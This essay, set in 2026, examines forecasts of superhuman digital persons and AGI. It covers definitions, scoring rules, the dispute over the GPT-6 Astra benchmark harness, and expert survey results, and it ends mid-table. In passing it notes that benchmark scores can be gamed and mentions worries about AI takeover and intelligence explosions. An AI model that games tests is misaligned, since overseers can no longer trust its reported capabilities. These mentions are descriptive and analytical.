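# Forecasts of Superhuman Digital Persons and Their Base Rates

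## What the forecast claims and how to make it checkable

A superhuman digital person would be software that acts on its own, has a mind recognisably like a human one and far exceeds the best human experts at almost all mental work. No such software is known to exist. Many researchers, futurists and heads of AI companies have predicted it within a few decades. Others expect it to take centuries, and some think it will never exist. Which forecast is right matters a great deal, because anyone with enough computers can copy software and run it faster, so a handful of digital persons could become a very large population far more quickly than a human population could grow.

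Because there is no past record of digital persons, a forecaster can look at comparable cases, such as other inventions that people predicted long in advance, and count how many arrived and how soon. The resulting frequency is called a base rate. It is useful only once it is clear what would qualify as success, and defining that takes some work here because the prediction combines several claims in one sentence.

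### The parts of the claim

The forecast is that by a stated year there will be software persons that are autonomous, human-like and far more intelligent than people. This includes human-level ability, which most writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans across nearly all mental work. It also includes the stronger claim of superintelligence, meaning AI whose mental abilities far exceed those of the best humans in almost every field. Autonomy is a separate requirement, which means the software chooses and carries out its own steps over long periods without a person directing each one. Another is a human-like mind, with a character, lasting aims and a memory of its own past. Many people who say "person" also mean that the software can have experiences such as pain or pleasure. The forecast also needs a date, because without one it could never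 be proved wrong.

A system can have some of these parts without the others. A chess program can beat every human champion but do nothing else. GPT-6 Astra, a model that the AI company OpenAI released in September 2026, has much wider skills. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model with helping to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the best earlier bound of 240. The model can also fill in forms, organise a calendar and test software on a user's computer. It has a good deal of autonomy within these tasks, but the user sets them. A whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. An emulation of an ordinary accountant would have a human mind in every respect that an observer could check, but only an accountant's abilities.

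The forecast is true only if every part of it is true, so it can be no more probable than its least probable part. Someone who sees a 90% chance of AGI by 2066, but only a 10% chance of software with a human-like mind by then, cannot consistently give the whole forecast more than 10%.

### Three definitions of digital people and digital minds

Writers use "digital people" and "digital minds" for different things. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, explains what he means by "digital people" in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. His central case is a simulation of a specific person in a virtual environment. The simulation would react to virtual hunger or a virtual inbox just as that person would. He also includes entities quite unlike us, provided we could still properly think of them as "descendants"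 of humanity.

Karnofsky assumes that digital people are conscious, and he defends the assumption in a companion piece, Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*. He imagines someone replacing the neurons in his brain, one at a time, with electronic devices that receive and send the same signals, so that his behaviour never changes. If his experience faded along the way, he would notice and might remark on it, but the setup rules out that change in behaviour. He concludes that the finished electronic brain would be as conscious as the original. The argument persuades only those who accept that noticing a loss of experience must show up in behaviour, and that experience depends on the pattern of processing and not on the material. *Digital people*, a reply on the blog Experience Machines, discusses whether it matters if the material is biological or silicon. Karnofsky thinks most of the practical consequences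 would hold even if he were wrong about consciousness, since copies without it could work just as hard and would still believe themselves conscious.

Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds*. They defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, whether an AI system or a brain simulation. The system's capacity for welfare, meaning for its life to go well or badly, also had to be at least roughly that of a typical human. The definition does not require intelligence, personality or independence.

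Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, takes the opposite course and leaves experience aside because nobody knows how to observe it. He lists five traits that an outsider can look for:

- goals that stay consistent over time and across contexts
- a stable and distinctive personality
- the ability to navigate an environment, digital or physical, in open-ended ways
- the ability to learn and to change in beliefs or interests
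- general intelligence or mental flexibility

A system needs several of these traits, but not all of them. For some of his estimates, Shiller scores each of the five traits as 1 (low), 2 (moderate) or 3 (high), adds the scores to get a total *n* from 5 to 15, and computes a degree of "mindedness" as *n*²/225. He squares the total because he thinks the traits reinforce one another.

Suppose an AI agent reasons very well and handles a computer with ease (3 and 3), but begins every session afresh, with no lasting goals, no character of its own and no learning (1, 1 and 1). Its marks add up to 9, so its mindedness is 81/225, or 36%. If a permanent memory and a steady persona raise the three low marks to 2, its mindedness rises to 144/225, or 64%, although its intelligence has not changed. Oddly, the lowest possible score is not zero. A pocket calculator, which gets the minimum mark on every trait,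 scores 25/225, or about 11%.

| | Present-day AI agent | Emulation of an ordinary person |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's digital people | Not the central case; might qualify as a "descendant", a term with no test attached | Yes, the central case |
| Caviola and Saad's digital minds | Unknown, since it depends on whether the agent has experiences | Yes, if the emulation has experiences |
| Shiller's digital minds | Partly, depending on memory, persona and lasting goals | Yes, with top or near-top marks |

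The emulated accountant fits every definition well, and none of the definitions requires ability beyond the human level, so a forecast of digital people or digital minds is not yet a forecast of superhuman ones. The meaning of a given number also depends on whose definition of digital minds it uses. In late 2025, Shiller called digital minds largely hypothetical even by his observable criteria. A few product decisions about memory and character could change that within a year or two, but they would not help answer Caviola and Saad's question.

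### Probabilities, base rates and scores

If a forecaster says flatly that digital persons will exist by 2066, the prediction will turn out right or wrong, but nobody learns much from one such result. Most serious forecasts give a probability instead. When the date is uncertain, forecasters often state a median, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. For a group, the median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. Published figures often combine the two, giving the middle answer among experts who each named a 50% year. Some medians also carry a condition, such as "if it happens before 2100 at all", and a reader who ignores the condition will think the forecast is earlier than it is.

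A forecaster usually starts from a base rate, which requires a reference class, the set of cases the forecaster treats as comparable. The right class is seldom obvious. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a person deciding whether to found a start-up. She could use the success rate of start-ups, of all new businesses, of start-ups founded by people she knows, or of her own past projects. Each class gives a different number, and each is defensible. The problem is worse for digital persons because there are no closely similar events.

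Once the outcomes are known, readers can check the forecasts in two ways. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome across all forecasts, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Suppose Anna gives 70% to each of ten events, and seven of them happen. She is perfectly calibrated. Each event that happened adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each that did not adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, so her Brier score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21. That is only a little better than the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 50% every time. Ben gives 90% to the seven events that happened and 20% to the other three. He is less well calibrated than Anna, since all of his 90% events happened and none of his 20%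 events did, but his score is 0.019 because he distinguished the events that happened from those that did not. A third forecaster who was certain that all ten would happen scores 0.30, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

This kind of scoring works poorly for rare events. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophic pandemic each year. For 49 quiet years, a forecaster who always says 0% has a perfect score, while one who correctly says 2% looks slightly worse. If the pandemic strikes in year 50, their average scores over the whole period are 0.0200 and 0.0196, so even 50 years of forecasts barely distinguish them. The first digital person can arrive only once, so a good record of saying "not this year" is weak evidence that a forecaster knows when it will come.

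### Resolution criteria and the meaning of AGI

Scoring a forecast also requires agreement on what happened. Resolution criteria are rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a forecast came true. Sempere cites a colleague, Misha Yagudin, who knows of at least five ways forecasters have turned "human-level AGI" into a question. Two forecasters who use different versions may give different dates even if they expect the same events.

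Metaculus, a website where members of the public post forecasts, has two well-known AGI questions. One asks when "weakly general" AI will become publicly known. As *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists them, its four tests are all within reach of a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a human and try to tell them apart, at the standard of a chatbot contest called the Loebner Silver Prize
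- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge of the world
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

A copy of the question attributed to Our World in Data (2023) includes the rule for settling it. The question is settled when someone demonstrates a system that does all this, or when developers credibly and confidently state that their existing system can. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

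The requirement that a single system pass every test has already made a difference. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a claim by the business professor Ethan Mollick that AI had met every test except the Atari game. He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. Even if he is right about all three, these results don't meet the requirement, because each came from a different model.

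Metaculus opened the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, in August 2020. A copy of the question on Manifold, another forecasting site, describes the main requirement as a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio, and the judges try hard to identify the machine. The question also requires enough robotic skill to assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

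The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts and of forecasters with strong records, uses a different kind of definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by the standards of 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and must cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labour. The event panellists forecast is that more than half of them will agree that such a system exists.

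| | Metaculus, weakly general AI | Metaculus, first general AI | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Four set tests at student level | Long adversarial Turing test and further tests | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation |
| Physical skill | None | Robotic assembly | None |
| Cost limit | None | None | Five times human labour |
| Who settles it | Demonstration or developers' statement; vote if disputed | Demonstration, developers' statement or vote | More than half the panellists |

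A forecaster who gives the same date for all of these definitions has probably overlooked how they differ. The weak Metaculus question is the easiest to settle, but a system could pass it even if hardly anyone would trust that system with a job. LEAP's standard is much closer to what people mean by AGI, but no one can test every occupation, so a panel has to judge the outcome and may not agree until some years after the fact. A system could also do everything that the definition requires and still fail because running it exceeds the cost limit.

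### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, people used these definitions to argue about whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra fits the definition. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Three days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived.

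Part of the case rested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports two scores for the same model under different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long sessions. With the adapter and its reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7%, far above its best result without the adapter.

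OpenAI says in its launch material that the settings better match real use and do not specifically target this test. It had already argued this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), using results from an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The argument has some force, because a human player also remembers what she was thinking one move ago. But scores obtained with the adapter can't be fairly compared with scores from models that ran without it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for Sol, which had used the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large jump over Sol.

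ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI on the basis of either number. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra did well on efficiency, needing fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels when it used the adapter. But ARC Prize objected that its games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals, unlike most of life. It also expects a future AGI to solve them in the standard harness too.

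Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies' claims, was harsher about calling Astra AGI than about the model itself. His first reaction, quoted on a physics forum by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, was that reports suggested "a genuine advance", but he replied to Huang's announcement that it came with no evidence and no definitions. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports his estimate that Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Earlier in the year, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high benchmark scores, which can often be gamed, are no substitute for flexibility in the real world. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving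 the goalposts, because he had helped write another definition of AGI and several of the ten criteria look more like superintelligence. That complaint seems fair about the criteria, but it doesn't answer his objection that Huang gave no definition.

OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Information Age, defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman could be right if "most" and "valuable" are read loosely. The Metaculus rules require one system to pass a list of tests, and Brockman expressed only a general feeling about an era. OpenAI's launch page reports neither a Turing test nor a run at *Montezuma's Revenge*.

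LEAP's definition is even further from being met. In OpenAI's own table, Astra scores 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, and 72.6% on a test of computer use. These scores don't measure the share of any occupation's work that Astra can do, so they can't settle whether it meets the definition, but they don't support the claim that it is superior on 90% of tasks in every office job. Cost might be an obstacle too. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts, many more than the number of games in the benchmark.

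The episode also showed that a resolution rule should name the source and date of any figure it relies on. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found five altered metrics, including a hallucination rate that changed from 4.2% to 2% and back.

### The claim to judge

The forecast can be worded so that a panel could settle it: by 31 December 2066, at least one software system will exist that outperforms the best human experts in almost every field of mental work, pursues aims over months without a person directing its steps, and keeps a recognisably human-like character and memory throughout. A panel of independent experts decides by majority, based on demonstrations that outsiders have repeated, with any harness disclosed.

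A single system has to do all of this, so a system that is brilliant at mathematics and a separate one that is a charming companion do not together count as a digital person. A brain emulation qualifies only if its work is better than the experts', not just faster. There is no cost limit, because the claim is about whether such a system exists, not whether it succeeds commercially. The claim does not cover whether the system has subjective experience, because people who disagree about that accept no common test. That question needs its own probability.

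A second version keeps the same conditions but allows 300 years, to the end of 2326. If the 2066 version is true, this one is too, so a consistent forecaster must give it at least as high a probability. The difference between the two probabilities is the chance that the first superhuman digital person arrives after 2066 but before the end of 2326.

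## What is now predicted for human-level AI

The probability of the whole claim cannot exceed the probability of human-level AI by 2066. Published dates for human-level AI range from "already here" to 2116. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about the technology, but a surprising amount comes from how the questions are worded and who is asked.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of expert forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It asked AI researchers almost the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, October 2025) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered.

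AI Impacts listed everyone who had published in any of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal) during the previous year, and wrote to the roughly 20,000 whose addresses it could find. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives a response rate of 15%, compared with 4% for another recent survey of AI researchers. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about the dangers of AI would have no special reason to reply. AI Impacts also paid respondents and sent many reminders.

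About 85% of those invited didn't answer, and their views may differ from those of respondents. To check, AI Impacts looked up details of many non-respondents. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and those who did reply expected human-level machines sooner than others. Considering only this difference, the survey's date would have been slightly earlier if everyone had replied. People who work on AI safety were probably keener than most to take part, but only about a tenth of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

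Some critics question the respondents' expertise. In a forum thread about the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one participant doubted that such a broad group were all experts. Another replied that the aim was to survey people who publish in machine learning, few of whom have thought at length about its long-term effects. Grace and her colleagues concede the main point, describing their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Someone who has spent ten years improving image recognition knows a lot about what is hard today but has had no practice predicting when inventions will arrive.

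Survey answers could also be biased by who chooses to work on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. The problem is worse in narrower samples. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that the largest group in a well-known survey from 2012 and 2013 was 72 attendees of a conference on AGI, who might be expected to think it was coming soon. AI Impacts surveys a much wider population, most of whom work on more specialized problems than AGI.

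### How three answers become one date

The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to consider whether such machines would be feasible, not whether anyone would use them. They also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

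Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, in one of two formats. Half were given fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half were given fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability of HLMI by each. The format made a large difference, though it shouldn't have. Respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, around 2040, while those given fixed dates put it 34 years away, in 2057. AI Impacts pooled the two sets of answers.

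To turn the answers into a forecast, Grace and her colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. This smooth curve has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches over time. It gives a probability for every year, including years the respondent never considered. With only two numbers to fit three pairs, the curve usually passes close to the pairs rather than exactly through them. The researchers then averaged everyone's curves year by year.

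In the published figures, the average probability of HLMI is 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Individual forecasts vary widely around that average, and 2047 is not the date a typical respondent would name. For example, if four respondents gave HLMI by 2047 probabilities of 95%, 80%, 20% and 5%, the average would be 50%, although none of the four thinks the chances are even.

The curves also add assumptions. A gamma distribution always climbs to 100% eventually, so someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that machines will never do everything will look like someone who expects HLMI very late. And if a respondent gives only 15% for 50 years ahead, the date at which her curve reaches 50% is an extrapolation. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a later reanalysis of the same data, treats both the fitting and the averaging as judgement calls. The difference between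 2047 and, say, 2044 therefore doesn't mean much.

### Why full automation comes 70 years later

AI Impacts asked a separate group of the 2023 respondents about the full automation of labour, defined as the point when unaided machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave this a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after the 50% date for HLMI.

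The two answers are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in any job, so a consistent forecaster should consider full automation at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. AI Impacts assigned respondents to the questions at random, 1,714 to HLMI and 774 to full automation, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of people. Grace and her colleagues say they do not know the reason for it.

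One possible explanation is the questions that came just before. Respondents in the full-automation group first predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and predicted a date for that too. They therefore had a very hard case in mind when they reached the question about all occupations. Respondents in the HLMI group did not answer these questions first, and "every task" may have made them think of typical tasks. AI Impacts could test this explanation by leaving out the preliminary questions for half of the full-automation group.

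Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The others could allow for wars, economic collapse or bans. This could explain some of the delay, but the others would have to think disruption very likely for it to explain most of the 69 years. The assumption has also become harder to interpret, because it isn't clear whether an agreed slowdown would count as a "major negative disruption". In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff that he was open to it, according to a *Bloomberg* article published in Greek by Insider.gr.

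A post on the forum LessWrong, *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, considers whether people answered the full-automation question as if it were about adoption, despite the instruction not to. If so, they were predicting that employers will keep hiring people for more than 50 years after machines can do the same work better and more cheaply. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 50% chance that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. His milestone is easier to reach than full automation, but his estimate suggests that slow adoption alone would not produce a gap of seven decades.

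Expressing the difference in years also makes it look larger than it is. The combined forecast for HLMI rises from 10% to 50% in 20 years, or two percentage points a year. The forecast for full automation takes 79 years to rise as much, or about half a point a year. On a curve that flat, a ten-point drop in confidence delays the 50% date by about 20 years. In 2047, when HLMI reaches 50%, full automation would be at about 15% if its curve rose in a straight line. The inconsistency is still serious, but it is easier to believe that a change of wording lowered confidence by 35 points than that it added 69 years.

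Some evidence favors the earlier date. Grace and her colleagues also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years of the HLMI forecast and far from the 93 of full automation. This estimate relies on the same people's opinions, so it isn't an independent check, but it doesn't depend on how they imagine "all tasks" or "all occupations". On the other hand, thinking about specific difficult jobs may make people more realistic, which would favor the later date. A cautious reader will treat the two dates as a range.

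Both questions also cover physical work, such as surgery and wiring a house. The 2066 claim requires only mental work, which AI could be able to do before either date.

### How the dates have moved

| Survey year | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
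| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation appeared in the first round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, puts HLMI 45 years away and full automation 122 years away. The HLMI date hardly moved for the next six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a separate survey from late 2019 with a slightly easier definition ("every or almost every task"), gives 2060. Its re-survey of a small panel suggested a shift from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

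Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the date researchers forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during that period, which presumably influenced them. However, 15 of the 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey had later dates in the newer rounds than in 2016. Researchers whose forecast moves 13 years in 14 months can't have held it firmly, and they could change it again just as quickly.

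AI Impacts carried out the next round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates in the last row of the table come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (10%), then removed 472 people it had invited by mistake.

According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey think it probably under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts recruits. That may push the survey's date later. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which the academics were more sceptical of explosive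 growth than the company researchers. The survey's answers were also 21 months old when they were published, so the 2042 date reflects what researchers thought well before the models of 2026.

### LEAP's forecast and its hidden condition

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments), how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming that this does happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

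A headline that says "experts expect AGI by 2050" drops the condition. The probability of AGI by a given year is the probability that it comes before 2100, multiplied by the probability that it comes by that year if it comes before 2100:

| Year | If AGI comes before 2100 | Without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% |

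The unconditional median is the year by which the conditional probability of AGI reaches 62.5% (0.50 / 0.80). This is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057, seven years later than the conditional one. Superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% probability, and their conditional median was 2047, so their unconditional probability of AGI by 2047 is about 40%.

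These figures are approximate, because the 80% and the 50% are both medians and may come from different people. Suppose three panellists put the probability of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95%, and their conditional probabilities for 2050 are 50%, 30% and 90%. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%, but the panellists' individual products are 25%, 24% and 85.5%, with a median of 25%. If the conditional answers were 30%, 90% and 50% instead, the medians of the two answers would be the same, but the median product would be 47.5%. The only exact method is to multiply each person's two answers before taking the median.

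The 80% is the probability that the median expert gives to the event. It doesn't directly measure how many panellists expect AGI, though the two are especially easy to confuse here because the event is itself a vote. A panellist who expects 60% of her colleagues to agree by 2070 might be almost certain that the vote will pass, or might think that a small change in opinion would defeat it.

The definition is also uncertain. The main text of the announcement sets the 90th-percentile standard and the cost limit, but a footnote to its first mention of AGI timelines describes a system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote's standard of skill is higher, but its range of work is looser and it has no cost limit. Comparisons between LEAP's dates and others are best based on the wording that the panellists saw.

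The institute chooses the experts, who include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. This mix avoids relying entirely on people who build AI, but experts from outside the field may be slower to notice technical changes. Requiring a majority of the panel to agree also pushes the date later.

### A poll from October 2026

Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, a month after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Romanian site Playtech reports the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Of the researchers, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and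 3.9% said it was impossible.

The first three groups, 66% of these researchers, expect AGI no later than 2031. Most of the difference from 2042 may be due to the poll's definition of AGI and its choice of respondents, rather than a change in researchers' views. "A wide range" of tasks is a much lower standard than every task, and the definition does not compare costs. Cybernews also accepted people who had contributed only to preprints, papers that no journal or conference has yet reviewed. Researchers excited or alarmed by recent events may also be more willing to fill in an online poll about AGI.

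The sample is also small, and the 22.3% who think AGI exists are 23 people. Even if Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%.

Just over half of the respondents (52.4%) said that reaching AGI will take a fundamental breakthrough. If all 103 people answered both questions, 54 think a breakthrough is necessary and 68 think AGI exists or will exist within five years. These add up to 122, so at least 19 people must have given both answers. They may expect the breakthrough very soon or believe it has already happened. Some may have answered one question without thinking about the other.

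Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, the poll also counts how many people chose each range of dates and does not record how confident they were. If two-thirds of respondents choose a date before 2032 but are each only 55% sure of it, the group's average probability for a date before 2032 will be much lower than two-thirds.

### Forecasting sites and independent forecasters

Metaculus users can update their forecasts at any time, so the site can reflect news much sooner than a survey can. Grace and her colleagues report that its median year for AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys also moved their forecasts earlier over a similar period, but their dates remained more than a decade later than those on Metaculus.

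Metaculus users choose which questions to answer. People who follow AI closely are probably more likely to forecast when human-level AI will arrive, and people who think the idea is nonsense have little reason to keep returning to the question. Both effects would make the median forecast earlier. Metaculus also has two AGI questions, so a date quoted from the site means little without the question it answers.

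In 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a median date of 2043. Grace and her colleagues list two earlier estimates: Ajeya Cotra's from 2022, which was 2040, and Holden Karnofsky's from 2021, which was 2060. Articles still quote such dates, but each reflects the evidence available when the estimate was made, and Cotra has since become much more worried about the near future.

Unlike most commentators, Alexander gives probabilities for a range of dates. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks AI is in some sense already clever enough, but is too easily confused and not good enough at acting independently. In his view, trends in the length of the tasks it can complete suggest these weaknesses are shrinking. His reasons for later dates include a possible shortage of computing power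 around 2028 and the chance that AI will fail to learn on the job as people do. He also leaves some probability for being "fundamentally wrong about everything".

### Company leaders, insiders and sceptics

The heads of AI companies know about models that outsiders haven't seen. They also need investors and customers, and a claim that AGI is close can help attract both. Greg Brockman's remark about the "AGI era" at Astra's launch included no probability or date, so nobody can score it as a forecast.

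The most alarming recent predictions have come from people who worry about AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (November 2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, as saying that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. It would require software at least as good as people at AI research, though not necessarily at everything else. In the same article Cotra, who now works at the research organisation METR, says that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She is describing what a simple reading of the evidence would suggest, not giving her own forecast.

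These comments followed a report that METR released on 5 November. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic removed the most important data before publication, saying competitors could use it. A sceptic of intelligence explosions complained that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of the conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

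Journalists tend to quote people with striking things to say. Mother Jones stresses that the people who worry about AI taking over form a small world, and that most of them think extreme risks are a few years away, not a few months. A series of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with current and former staff of AI companies has a similar problem. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were the most likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

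Sceptics' forecasts are harder to collect because sceptics seldom give dates. Gary Marcus rejects the claim that Astra is AGI, but he could do so whether he expected AGI in 2030 or in 2130. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces academics' silence to the "AI winters", when AI researchers had a bad reputation for promising more than they could deliver. Afterwards, academics became wary of predictions and concentrated on rigorous results. A list of published forecasts therefore tends to leave out the people most cautious about making them, which makes the typical published date too early.

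According to the same paper, it has more recently become very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI will not do soon. When asked, some say AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task before long, yet they seem to carry on with their lives as before. Academics' caution is thus no longer good evidence that they expect a long wait.

### What the public expects

Pollsters more often ask the public whether they welcome AI than when it will reach a given level, but LEAP includes a public sample that answers some of the same questions as the experts. One question was when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

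The public also expects AI to matter less than experts and superforecasters do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked all three groups to rate AI's effect on society by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who took part in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

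Neither question is about AGI, so the answers don't show when the public expects it, but they suggest that the public would give a later date. This may be because the public pays less attention to technical progress, or has more experience of workplaces where new technology arrives late and works badly.

### The forecasts at the end of 2066

The forecasts have different dates and conditions, so the table compares what each implies for the same day, 31 December 2066.

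| Forecast | Event | Implied probability by the end of 2066 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 and 2024 surveys | HLMI: every task, including physical ones | Above 50% |
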